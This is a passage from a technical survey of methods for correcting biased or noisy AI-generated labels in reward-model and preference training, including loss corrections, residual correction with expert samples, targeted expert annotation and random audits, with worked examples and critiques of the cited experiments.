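L₁ = [(1 − a)ℓ₁ − bℓ₀] / (1 − a − b)

L₀ = [(1 − b)ℓ₀ − aℓ₁] / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, L₁ is 1.29ℓ₁ − 0.29ℓ₀. Using L₁ and L₀ has the same effect as replacing the label 1 with 1.29 and the label 0 with −0.14. Cai and colleagues' backward correction gives a checker's rewards the same values.

For preference pairs with a flip rate e, both error rates equal e. If e is 0.2 and the true reward gap is 2, labels favour the better output 72.8% of the time. The corrected loss converts this to (0.728 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 88%, so the fitted gap is 2 instead of the 0.99 that the uncorrected loss would give.

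The correction gives each label more weight, which amplifies chance variation. It also works less well when the reward model can memorise individual examples. One of the two terms in L₁ is negative, so the loss on a single output has no lower limit and keeps falling as the score rises. The errors cancel only across many similar outputs that the reward model scores similarly.

### Error rates for each example in CleanRM

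A single pair of rates is a poor description of a judge that errs mostly on hard cases, and noisy labels alone can't identify a separate rate for every example. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate these rates with the help of a few clean labels, meaning labels that the developer treats as correct. The method has five steps:

1. A neural network reads a prompt and a response and estimates a and b for that response.
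2. The program uses the estimates to turn the noisy label r into a corrected label, (r − a) / (1 − a − b).
3. It compares the corrected examples with the clean ones by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match one set of points to another. A match costs more if the two labels differ or if a language model represents the two texts differently.
4. Training adjusts the network's estimates to lower the total cost.
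5. A reward model then learns from the noisy labels through the corrected loss, with the estimated rates in place of the true ones.

Suppose most polite refusals are labelled "bad" in the noisy set and "good" in the clean set. The network can lower its loss by raising its estimate of b for refusals.

In the experiments, the clean and noisy sets contain different outputs, so this comparison doesn't fully determine the two rates. If half of the clean outputs in some region are good and 60% of the similar noisy ones are labelled "good", the labeller's rates could be a = 0.2 and b = 0, or a = 0.4 and b = 0.2. Pan and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true rates, but the proof assumes that the corrected labels come to separate good outputs from bad ones within each small region, which is close to assuming the result. The ambiguity may do little harm in practice, because correcting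 the labels with either pair of rates changes the average label in that region from 0.6 to 0.5, and the fitted score depends mainly on that average.

A second theorem is that the corrected loss is unbiased, meaning its average over the labeller's errors equals the loss on clean labels. This holds if the estimated rates are the true ones and a + b is below 1 for every output. The second condition fails for the worst systematic errors. If a judge always approves polite answers with harmful content, a = 1 for those answers and the formula fails. The judge's label is the same whether such an answer is harmful or not, so reweighting that label cannot recover the correct one. The theorem also applies only to a reward model fixed in advance, whereas training uses the same noisy labels to choose the reward model.

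Pan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets whose labels they treated as correct. They set aside 5% of the training labels as the clean set and flipped each remaining label with a probability that depended on another reward model's prediction for that example. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the correct labels that a reward model's scores explain. A model that always predicts the average label gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative value.

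| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss with one rate for all examples | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| TrainRef, the strongest competing method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating rates for each example produced most of the gain. On UltraFeedback, adding clean labels brought little further benefit beyond about 60% of the clean set, or 3% of the training data. CleanRM had a higher mean absolute error than several competitors, but overconfident scores do better on that measure, so R² is the better measure here.

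The researchers also used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train two language models, Qwen3-8B and a Llama model. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, Qwen3-8B's safety score was 0.665 with the uncorrected reward model, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.794 with CleanRM. The order was the same on the other safety tests and for the Llama model.

These results are encouraging for errors that depend on content in a regular way. But a reward model's predictions determined which labels were flipped, so another network of the same kind could probably learn the pattern fairly easily. A real judge may err because it lacks a fact, and similar texts can differ in whether judging them requires that fact. The main comparison also has no reward model trained only on the clean 5%, so it doesn't show how much the corrected noisy labels added. CleanRM works on single outputs, and Pan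 and colleagues leave preference pairs to future work.

### Residual correction

If experts label outputs that also have AI labels, a developer can skip the error rates and measure the difference directly. Suppose the AI labels favour the longer answer in 70% of all pairs. Experts then label a random sample of these pairs. In that sample, the AI labels favour the longer answer in 71% of pairs and the experts favour it in 62%. The AI labels overstate the preference by 9 points, so the corrected figure for the whole dataset is

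70% − (71% − 62%) = 61%

The result differs from the experts' 62% because the sample happened to contain slightly more pairs in which the AI labeller chose the longer answer, so the experts' figure is probably a little high as well. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It is unbiased however poor the AI labels are, as long as the sample is random.

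The AI labels affect how precise the estimate is. With 400 expert-checked pairs, an estimate from the expert labels alone has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. If the whole dataset is very large and the AI labeller disagrees with the experts on 15% of pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.9 points. If they disagree on 30%, the standard error is 2.7 points, so the developer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the AI labels.

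A later version of the method avoids most of this risk by multiplying the adjustment for the sample by a weight λ:

estimate = 62% + λ(70% − 71%)

Setting λ = 0 gives the experts' figure, and λ = 1 gives the full correction. The best λ depends on how closely the two sets of labels are correlated. With 15% disagreement it is about 0.73, and the standard error falls to 1.8 points. But the developer has to estimate λ from the same small sample. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Mani and colleagues that the weighted version can be worse than expert labels alone unless the correlation is high enough for the sample size.

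### Debiased losses for preference training

The same subtraction works for a training loss. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply it to DPO, which trains a policy directly on preference pairs. Their method, Debiased DPO, first calculates the usual loss on a large set of pairs with AI labels. It then calculates the loss on a small set of human-labelled pairs twice, once with AI labels and once with the human ones, and subtracts the difference from the first loss:

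debiased loss = loss(AI labels, large set) − [loss(AI labels, checked set) − loss(human labels, checked set)]

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the last two losses are equal on any pair where the labels agree. Where the labels disagree, the losses differ by the reward gap between the two responses. If the AI labeller chose a long answer and the human chose a short one, the correction adds the long answer's reward minus the short answer's reward to the loss, and training reduces that difference. Across many pairs, the strength of this effect depends on the average product of the AI labeller's error and the difference in length, the same quantity that shifts the fitted reward in Du and colleagues' analysis. Debiased DPO therefore corrects the bias towards length without anyone having to identify it first.

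The checked pairs often come from an older dataset, in which a different model wrote the responses. The AI labeller's average error on those responses may not equal its error on the current ones. If it overrates long answers and the older model rarely wrote any, the checked set will understate the bias. Xia and colleagues therefore weight each checked pair by

w = [π_new(A) / π_old(A)] × [π_new(B) / π_old(B)]

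where π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the current model and the older one give to each response. If the current model is twice as likely as the older one to write A and three times as likely to write B, the pair counts six times.

These weights can become extreme for long texts. If the current model gives each word of a 200-word answer a probability only 2% higher, the ratio for the answer is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52, and two such answers give the pair a weight of more than 2,700. A few pairs could then determine the whole correction. The weights also adjust only for differences in the responses, not for differences between the two sets of prompts. Xia and colleagues report that the method improved results in sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, and came close to training on human labels in all three.

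### Debiased labels for image models

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, use nearly the same loss for models that generate images. They also show that it is equivalent to changing the labels. An unchecked pair keeps its AI label, and a checked pair gets

AI label + (all pairs / checked pairs) × (human label − AI label)

In the main experiments, people had labelled 1,250 of 5,000 pairs, so the ratio of all pairs to human-labelled pairs is 4. If the AI label is 1 and the human label is 0, the new label is 1 − 4 = −3. When the reward gap is zero, this label moves the gap seven times as strongly as an ordinary label of 0. If people had labelled only 1% of the pairs, the ratio would be 100 and the new label would be −99, so one careless human label could cancel the influence of many good ones.

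A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, labelled the other 3,750 pairs. It agreed with people on slightly more than 80% of pairs in a separate sample. The table shows average PickScores on one of the two datasets for two image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. PickScores come from a reward model trained on human preferences between images.

| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
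|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

DeDPO roughly equalled training on four times as many human labels, though the differences are small. Pham and colleagues also tried labels from CLIP, which agreed with people only about half the time. Such labels contain almost no information about preferences, so a correct method should do about as well with them as with the 1,250 human labels alone. DeDPO did so in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. In the fourth, Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the dataset above, it scored 21.90 with CLIP's labels, almost the same as with Qwen's. Something other than better labels evidently raised the score there, and it may also explain part of the gain with Qwen.

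The tests with more AI labels give clearer support. Pham and colleagues used about 1,200 human-labelled pairs and increased the number of AI-labelled pairs from 3,000 to 98,000. Ordinary DPO's score peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI-labelled pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000. DeDPO's score stayed between 21.89 and 21.96 at the sizes they report. These results agree with the theory that more labels from a biased labeller make the reward model or policy more likely to learn the bias.

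The correction also needs an AI labeller that has not learned from the checked labels. A labeller that has memorised them will agree with people on the checked pairs, so the measured difference will be close to zero even if the labeller is often wrong on other pairs.

### Partial correction in ABC-Align

Adding AI labels to an unbiased correction improves its precision only up to a point. The standard error of 1.8 points in the length example is already calculated for an unlimited number of AI labels, so only more expert labels can lower it. Frankel and colleagues prove a similar limit for the gradient, the direction in which each training step changes the model. They show that the variance of any unbiased correction in this family stays above S / n, where n is the number of expert labels in the step and S is the part of the variation in the expert-label gradients that can't be predicted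 from the AI-label gradients.

Their method, ABC-Align, gets below this limit by accepting some bias. It applies only a fraction α of the correction, and the best fraction is

α = B² / (B² + S / n)

where B is the size of the AI labels' bias. In the length example, B is 9 points, and S / n is the square of the 1.8-point standard error. This gives α = 0.96, which is almost the full correction. With only 20 checked pairs the standard error would be about 8 points and α would be 0.56. ABC-Align would then leave 44% of the bias in place, because a full correction based on so few labels would add too much chance variation.

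The developer doesn't know B or S, so the program adjusts the weights during training by comparing the gradients from AI and expert labels. To test this on reward models, Frankel and colleagues trained the scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a public dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs. They treated the original labels on 5% of the training pairs as expert labels and had smaller reward models label the rest. The table shows accuracy on separate pairs.

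| AI labeller | Labeller's accuracy | Expert labels only | Both, uncorrected | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The first four results in the bottom row are as expected from a useless labeller, since uncorrected labels did harm and the unbiased correction made no use of them. ABC-Align still gained 5 points over expert labels alone. That gain probably comes from steadier training and not from the AI labels' content, and steadier training may also contribute to the results in the other rows. In another experiment, with 1% expert labels and random flips in 20% of the others, ABC-Align reached 77%, compared with 70% for the unbiased correction. But in a later test with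 more expert labels and fewer flips, ABC-Align reached only about 68%, which is hard to reconcile with the 77%.

ABC-Align also did best when used to train policies directly. With DPO and 5% expert labels, the policy ranked 72% of separate pairs correctly, compared with 69% for the unbiased correction and 64% for expert labels alone. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, the policy trained with ABC-Align solved 72.1% of problems with 5% expert-scored prompts and stayed 1.5 to 2 points ahead of the unbiased correction.

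The method is designed to keep total error low, which may not be what a developer wants if one kind of mistake is dangerous. A mistake that affects 1% of the pairs adds little to B, so ABC-Align may correct only part of it. An unbiased correction would remove the mistake on average, but a small random sample may contain too few examples to show it. With 100 checked pairs, there is a 37% chance that none contains the mistake.

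### Weights for hard cases

Checking more hard cases would reveal rare errors more reliably, but it would bias the plain residual correction. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs are hard, and the AI labels overstate the preference for longer answers by 45 points on those pairs and by 5 points on the others. The overall bias is 0.1 × 45 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 points, as before. If experts check 200 hard pairs and 200 others, the average difference in their sample will be about 25 points. The plain correction would then lower the estimate from 70% to 45%, instead of the correct 61%.

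The remedy is to weight each checked pair by one divided by its chance of selection. The experts check 200 of the 1,000 hard pairs, a chance of one in five, so each of these gets a weight of 5. They check 200 of the 9,000 others, so each of those gets a weight of 45. The weighted average difference is

(200 × 5 × 45 + 200 × 45 × 5) / 10,000 = 9 points

A training loss needs the same weights. Pham and colleagues note that their correction can weight each example separately when the checked and unchecked pairs differ. They found little gain from this, but they usually chose the pairs to check at random, which makes all the weights equal.

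Every pair must have some chance of being selected for expert checking. If experts check only suspected hard cases, the developer cannot estimate how the AI labeller errs on the rest, however the expert labels are weighted. The developer also has to record each pair's selection probability, which is easy when a program draws pairs at random within groups but impossible when reviewers pick whatever looks suspicious.

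Choosing more hard cases doesn't always make the overall estimate more precise. Suppose the AI labeller and the experts disagree on 55% of hard pairs and 7% of ordinary ones. A random sample of 400 pairs would then estimate the bias with a standard error of about 1.7 points. A sample split evenly between hard and ordinary pairs would do no better, because each ordinary pair in it would represent 45 others. The best split is about 80 hard pairs and 320 ordinary ones, which lowers the standard error to 1.5 points. A developer who wants to correct the labels on hard cases, rather than estimate the overall bias, should check many more of them.

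The developer needs these weights only when using the checked pairs to adjust the loss on unchecked ones. If the expert labels only replace the AI labels on the checked pairs, the developer can choose which pairs to check in any way, but the errors in the other labels remain.

### The factor-of-two limit

Frankel and colleagues cite a theorem by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) about using an AI judge to measure another model's accuracy. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, however many outputs the judge labels.

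A simple case shows where the factor comes from. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge grades 90% of the model's answers correctly. The judge's errors would be most useful if it rejected all of the wrong answers, which are 10% of the total, and an equal number of correct ones. Every answer it accepted would then be correct, and half of those it rejected would be wrong.

Without the judge, each randomly chosen expert label has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With unlimited AI labels, the developer knows that the judge rejects exactly 20% of answers, and the only remaining uncertainty is how many of those are wrong. The variance within that group is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which contributes 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 to the total. The judge reduces the number of expert labels needed by a factor of 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8. For a model with accuracy p and an equally accurate judge, the same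 calculation gives a factor of 2p, which approaches 2 as p approaches 1. Most judges would save fewer expert labels. For example, a judge that approved every answer would also be right 90% of the time but would save none.

The limit matters most to developers of the strongest models, who may have no better model to use as a judge. It doesn't apply when the judge is clearly more accurate than the model it judges, or when the developer accepts some bias, as in ABC-Align. The limit is about measuring accuracy, and the number of expert labels needed to train a good reward model may follow a different rule.

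The calculation also assumes that experts check answers at random. In the same example, 100 random expert labels would measure the model's accuracy with a standard error of 3 points without the judge and 2.2 points with it. If the experts checked mostly rejected answers and the developer weighted the results correctly, the standard error could fall to about 1 point, which would take 900 random labels without a judge. An error this small is possible only because the judge in the example never accepts a wrong answer. If it accepted some wrong answers, the experts would have to check more of the accepted answers too, and the method would save fewer labels.

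## Trials of sending hard cases to human experts

Experts can also correct AI labels one at a time. If they pick examples at random and the AI labeller is right 80% of the time, four out of five checks only confirm a correct label. Targeted annotation sends experts the examples that the AI labeller most likely got wrong. To find these, the developer needs a sign of likely error that is available before an expert checks the example.

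### Signals of a doubtful label

A pair may need expert review if it has a small or negative reward gap, meaning that a reward model trained on the AI labels scores the response labeled as better only slightly above the other one, or below it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ranked the pairs in HH-RLHF by reward gap, and the labels with the most negative gaps were often wrong.

Another sign of a hard case is low confidence. *CoAct* (2026) describes two earlier methods that use this sign. One selects the prompts with the highest predictive entropy, where the language model spreads its probability over many different responses. The other selects the pairs of responses whose predicted preference is closest to even.

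These signs can point to different pairs. If the reward gap is −3, the model gives the label a probability of only 5%, so an expert who corrects it prevents the label from strongly training the model in the wrong direction. If the gap is 0.1, the two responses may be almost equally good, and correcting the label gains little. But a small gap can also mean that the reward model hasn't learned to detect an important difference, in which case an expert is especially useful.

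Developers can also have several models label the same example and look for disagreement. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, measure this with normalised vote entropy:

D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

Here n is the number of models and p_c is the share that chose label c. With six models, D is 0 if all agree, 0.25 if one dissents, 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if each gives a different label. On a preference pair with only two possible verdicts, D can't exceed 0.39.

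### RLTHF step by step

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, built a method around the reward gap. They tested it on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a dataset of preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. The method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads a short description of the task and the criteria for a good response, then labels every pair.
2. The program trains a reward model with 8 billion parameters on these labels.
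3. It sorts the pairs by their reward gap, from the most positive to the most negative. Two bends in the resulting curve roughly separate a confident region at the top from a doubtful one at the bottom.
4. It flips the most contradictory labels without asking anyone. If the confident region begins at a gap of 3, for example, it flips the labels with gaps below −3.
5. People label the next pairs in the ranking, starting where the flipping stopped.
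6. The program assembles a new training set from the human-labelled pairs, each repeated four times, and the AI-labelled pairs with large positive gaps. It drops the doubtful pairs and a margin of pairs above them, which narrows in later rounds.
7. It trains a new reward model, sorts all the pairs again, including the dropped ones, and starts the next round.

Dropping doubtful pairs keeps their many wrong labels from outweighing the few human ones. Repeating a human label four times gives it four times the weight in the loss. Using a single copy slowed progress in the early rounds but sped it up later, while eight copies made the reward model overfit. Spreading the human labels over several rounds raised accuracy by up to 4.2 points compared with collecting them all at once.

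The researchers ran these rounds on a random quarter of each dataset. On HH-RLHF, accuracy on separate test pairs rose from GPT-4o's baseline of 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the data. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. The researchers then used the final reward models to label the full datasets and trained new reward models on those labels, which reached 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR.

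The 6% and 7% are shares of the whole dataset, but all the human labels went to one quarter of it. On HH-RLHF, people would have to label 6% of the 161,000 training pairs, which is about 9,700 pairs, or 24% of that quarter. If GPT-4o mislabelled about 25% of the pairs in that quarter, there would be almost as many human labels as errors to correct.

### The random baseline and the ablation

Xu and colleagues compared RLTHF with a baseline that added the same number of human labels to randomly chosen pairs. They report that, at 6% human labels, RLTHF's gain per label was 15.9 times the baseline's on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times the baseline's on TL;DR. The HH-RLHF figure implies that random labeling raised accuracy by only about one point. That is plausible, because if a quarter of the labels are wrong, replacing a random 6% of all the labels corrects only 1.5% of the dataset.

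The researchers also tested the method with parts switched off, using GPT-4o mini for the initial labels. The table shows accuracy after five rounds. By then, humans had labeled 5% of the full dataset in the versions that used human labels.

| Version | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| (Before the first round) | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, without repetition or dropping | 75.8% | 76.0% |
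| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Targeted human labels alone therefore added only 0.8 and 1.3 points, about as little as random labels added on HH-RLHF. Almost all of the improvement appeared only when the researchers combined human labels with repetition and dropping. Dropping was probably more important than repetition, since the method still worked with a single copy of each human label.

As the paper describes it, the random baseline neither repeated human labels nor dropped doubtful pairs. The 15.9-fold advantage therefore reflects the whole procedure, and the experiment doesn't show how much came from choosing hard cases. A fairer baseline would repeat its randomly assigned human labels as many times and drop the same doubtful pairs. The reward gap might still be useful in that baseline, because the program needs it to decide which pairs to drop.

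### The source of RLTHF's human labels

Xu and colleagues simulated the experts in these experiments instead of recruiting any. According to an appendix, they trained a reward model on all the human labels already in the public datasets, then flipped every label that didn't match the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They treated the resulting labels as correct in all their experiments.

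After this step, every label favours whichever response the reward model scored higher. The simulated expert is therefore a reward model, and the experiment measures how efficiently another reward model can learn to agree with it. This probably makes the task easier. In Wu's experiments, a smaller reward model trained on all of HH-RLHF's original labels was right on about two thirds of the test pairs, far below RLTHF's 91.8%. Unlike human experts, the simulated expert makes no errors from fatigue and cannot supply facts that its reward model failed to learn.

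The researchers flipped the labels because annotation errors in the public datasets would have been concentrated among the hard cases, so the method would have used human labels exactly where they were worst. They found that policies trained on the flipped labels did better than those trained on the original ones. This supports flipping as a way to clean the data, but it doesn't make the flipped labels a substitute for expert judgment.

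For the final comparison, the researchers used DPO to train policies directly on the labelled pairs. The table shows how often each policy's responses beat those of the model before preference training.

| Training labels | HH-RLHF, GPT-4o | TL;DR, GPT-4o | TL;DR, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% | 56.4% |
| AI and random human | 52.5% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
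| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% | 60.2% |

An AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged these comparisons. The researchers chose it because a GPT model might favour policies trained on GPT labels. Claude evidently didn't favour policies trained on AI labels in general, since those trained only on AI labels did worst. But it may still make some of the same mistakes as GPT-4o, and no people checked its judgments.

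RLTHF's lead over the all-human labels is small. With 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so leads of 2.1 to 2.4 points are only about two standard errors of the difference if the results are independent. Xu and colleagues attribute the lead to cleaner training data. The lead doesn't show that 6% of expert labels can be better than a full set, because the "all human" labels also came from a reward model.

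### Human labels as a guide in Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used labels from real human annotators mainly to find where a reward model was failing. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, and people helped curate about a million of these pairs over eight rounds.

In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it on human-labelled pairs. For each of these pairs, they then retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked data. They retrieved eight if the reward model had ranked the pair wrongly, and 8(1 − p), rounded up, if it had ranked the pair correctly, where p is the probability it gave the correct ranking. For example, they retrieved four pairs when p was 0.6 and only one when p was 0.95. A group of language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled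 pairs in the prompt as examples.

This procedure compares the reward model's predictions with human labels, so it can find mistakes that the model makes confidently, but only if the human-labelled set contains examples of the same mistake.

The researchers tested the parts of the procedure in the first round, using average scores on reward-model benchmarks. Curation by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with leaving them out. These comparisons show that human judgments added something the language models lacked, but none of them was between human labels on hard cases and human labels on random ones.

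Human labels helped more when annotators had more guidance and tools. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. Adding a description of the task and guidelines for judging that pair raised it to 72.1. The full protocol, in which annotators also used search engines, had a language model run code, and consulted other models, raised it to 74.2. The three versions used different subsets of the data, which alone could change scores by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 may be due to chance, but the gain of 3.2 is too large to be chance. Sending hard cases to people may therefore achieve little if they can't check the answers.

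No humans checked the remaining tens of millions of pairs. If the best reward model agreed with a pair's existing label, the program could keep that label, and it sent disagreements to language models. But if the original label and the reward model were both wrong, the error could go uncorrected. The curated set contained 26 million pairs. Adding discarded pairs with their labels flipped raised the largest reward model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the discarded labels were backwards.

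### Selective feedback for robots

*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) applied targeted annotation while a policy was learning to open and close doors, drawers and windows with a simulated robot arm. A vision-language model of the same type as CLIP scored each camera image by its similarity to the task description. The program added up the scores for each of two short clips and labeled the clip with the higher total as better.

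The program then calculates −log P, where P is the probability that the current reward model gives this label. If the result is below a lower threshold, the program accepts the label. If it exceeds 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, the program flips the label, because P is then below one in a thousand. Labels between the two thresholds are treated as uncertain, and a person labels a random sample of those pairs. The lower threshold changes during training so that the program accepts more labels early on, when the reward model's predictions are less stable.

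The human labels train the reward model. They also train two small sets of layers added to the vision-language model, so they can improve later AI labels. An additional training task, predicting the robot's movement from consecutive images, helps the vision-language model adapt as the policy changes. Without this task, success rates rose at first and then declined.

With 1,000 human labels, the method matched or exceeded PEBBLE, an earlier method that used 2,000 human labels and no AI labels. When the researchers transferred an adapted vision-language model to a related task, 500 further labels were enough to match PEBBLE with 2,000. The 500 labels don't include those used on the original task.

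Training on the vision-language model's labels alone led to almost no success, even when the program filtered and flipped them. Ghosh and colleagues explain that the reward model had learned from incorrect labels, so using it to judge those labels amplified the errors. RLTHF's version without human labels failed in a similar way.

A variant that requested human labels for random pairs did better than PEBBLE with the same number of labels, but worse than the full method. Like RLTHF's baseline, this variant omitted the filtering, so comparing it with the full method doesn't isolate the effect of how pairs were chosen. The paper doesn't say whether people or the simulator's reward function provided the "human" labels.

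### Active selection compared with random choice

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of selection. The study trained language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters by online DPO, in which the policy generates new responses throughout training and a labeller compares them. It tested two versions with the same number of labels. One chose response pairs at random. The other chose the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by the policy.

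Compared with random selection, active selection brought negligible improvements in win rate and took about 20 times as long per cycle of selecting, labelling and updating. It did prevent some failures in the weakest model, Gemma-2B. When that model was trained for harmlessness on labels from a safety reward model, random selection lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, with large differences between runs, while active selection left it almost unchanged.

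These results are evidence against the assumption that uncertain examples are always worth more, but they provide little evidence about expert correction. Other AI models provided all the labels, so selection determined only which pairs the policy learned from, and no expert replaced wrong labels. The method also preferred pairs with large reward differences, whereas a small difference would suggest that the label is doubtful. Oh and colleagues tested only this one selection rule.

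### Using disagreement to revise the instructions

An expert's answer to a hard case can also improve the instructions that AI labellers follow. Using transcripts of mathematics tutoring, He and colleagues studied this. Two education experts had written a codebook like those that guide human annotators, with definitions and examples for 29 kinds of tutoring move. The researchers did not train a reward model, but a developer could revise an LLM judge's grading instructions in the same way.

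Six language models from different companies used the initial codebook to label 6,595 statements by tutors. The researchers then selected statements the models disagreed on and compared three ways of using the experts' time. The experts edited codebook revisions proposed by a language model, answered its questions about unclear distinctions, or labelled 60 disputed statements each and explained their choices. In the last two cases, a language model used their input to rewrite the codebook.

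The six models then used each codebook to label 4,032 other statements whose labels the two experts had already agreed on. The table gives accuracy averaged over eight ways of combining the models' answers.

| Codebook | Accuracy | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 53.4% | – |
| Revised by a language model alone | 53.1% | – |
| Best version edited by experts | 53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Best version based on experts' answers | 60.5% | 3.0 hours |
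| Based on experts' labels and explanations | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Revised by experts over six months | 57.8% | About 300 hours, by their own estimate |

The final row does not show that three hours of work can replace six months, because the experts began the short tasks after finishing the long project and already knew the data and the difficult distinctions. The 300 hours also covered the wider project, including the labels used for the evaluation.

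Still, 120 explained labels improved the instructions for thousands of other examples. Correcting a rule, unlike correcting a single label, can also change labels on which the models had confidently agreed. The F1 score, which falls when a label is missed or wrongly applied, rose from 0.66 to 0.73 for tutoring moves with little disagreement among the models and from 0.30 to 0.57 for those with the most.

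The initial score of 0.66 also shows that models can agree fairly often and still be wrong. This is only indirect evidence of shared errors, because the researchers grouped tutoring moves by average disagreement, and even a move with a low average includes some disputed statements. The study also didn't test having experts explain randomly chosen cases, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from selecting disputed ones.

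### Confident errors and the random audit

Reward gaps, low confidence and disagreement can all miss a wrong label if the models share the mistake. Suppose an AI labeller mislabels 2,000 of 10,000 pairs. A signal marks 3,000 pairs as doubtful, and these contain 1,200 of the errors. The other 800 errors are among the 7,000 unmarked pairs. The table shows how many errors experts would find on average with 1,000 checks, if they chose pairs at random within each group.

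| Pairs | Wrong labels | 1,000 doubtful pairs checked | 1,000 random pairs checked | 800 doubtful and 200 confident pairs checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 doubtful | 1,200 | 400 | 120 | 320 |
| 7,000 confident | 800 | 0 | 80 | 23 |
| All 10,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 200 | 343 |

Checking only doubtful pairs finds twice as many errors as random checking, but even if the experts checked all 3,000 of them, they would miss the 800 errors in pairs where the reward model is confident. Those errors could also do disproportionate damage, because a reward model can be confident about a wrong label when the same mistake recurs in many pairs.

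A random audit of 200 confident pairs would find about 23 errors, at the cost of finding 57 fewer overall. It would put the error rate among confident pairs at about 11%, with a margin of roughly 4 points either way, so the developer would know that somewhere between 500 and 1,100 wrong labels remained. (Combining the two samples into one estimate, or using them to adjust the loss, requires the selection weights described earlier.)

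The 23 errors may also reveal a pattern. If most of them favour answers with outdated facts, experts can look for the same problem elsewhere. They could retrieve the eight most similar pairs for each error, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues did for their reward model's mistakes. This would require at most 184 more checks. Without such examples, there is no direct evidence of the mistake to use in a search for similar pairs or a method like CleanRM.

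A small audit can still miss a rare pattern. If one topic accounts for 1% of the confident pairs, an audit of 200 has a 13% chance of including none of them. A developer worried about a particular danger, such as wrong advice on drug doses, should therefore draw a separate sample of pairs on that topic.

RLTHF includes a human check of confident pairs, but it uses less than 0.1% of the data, or about 40 pairs for a quarter of HH-RLHF. If 11% of the labels were wrong, people would disagree with four or five of the 40, and the 89% agreement would look reassuring. The check is meant to detect a serious misunderstanding of the task, and 40 pairs may be enough for that.

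Automatically flipping labels can add confident errors, because it may also reverse correct labels in cases where the labeller didn't make its usual mistake. Including some flipped pairs in the random audit would show whether this happens.

Unanimous agreement among models has the same weakness. If six models each chose the wrong response in 20% of pairs, independently, only about one unanimous verdict in 4,000 would be wrong. But if all six made the same error on 2% of the pairs and erred independently on the rest, about 7% of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong. Using models from different companies may help, but they may have learned the same errors from similar training data.

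### Expert disagreement and cost

Experts also disagree with one another, and probably more often on hard cases. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyse how this affects quality control. In their model, an annotator considers a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise guesses. A careful annotator prefers response A with probability p, and an expert who checks the work prefers it with probability s. The chance that their labels agree is

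1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(s − 1/2)

If p and s are both 0.7, an annotator who is always careful agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs agrees 56.4%. Telling these two annotators apart with a 5% chance of error in either direction would take about 10,000 checked pairs. If p and s are both 0.95, the agreement rates are 90.5% and 82.4%, and about 190 pairs are enough.

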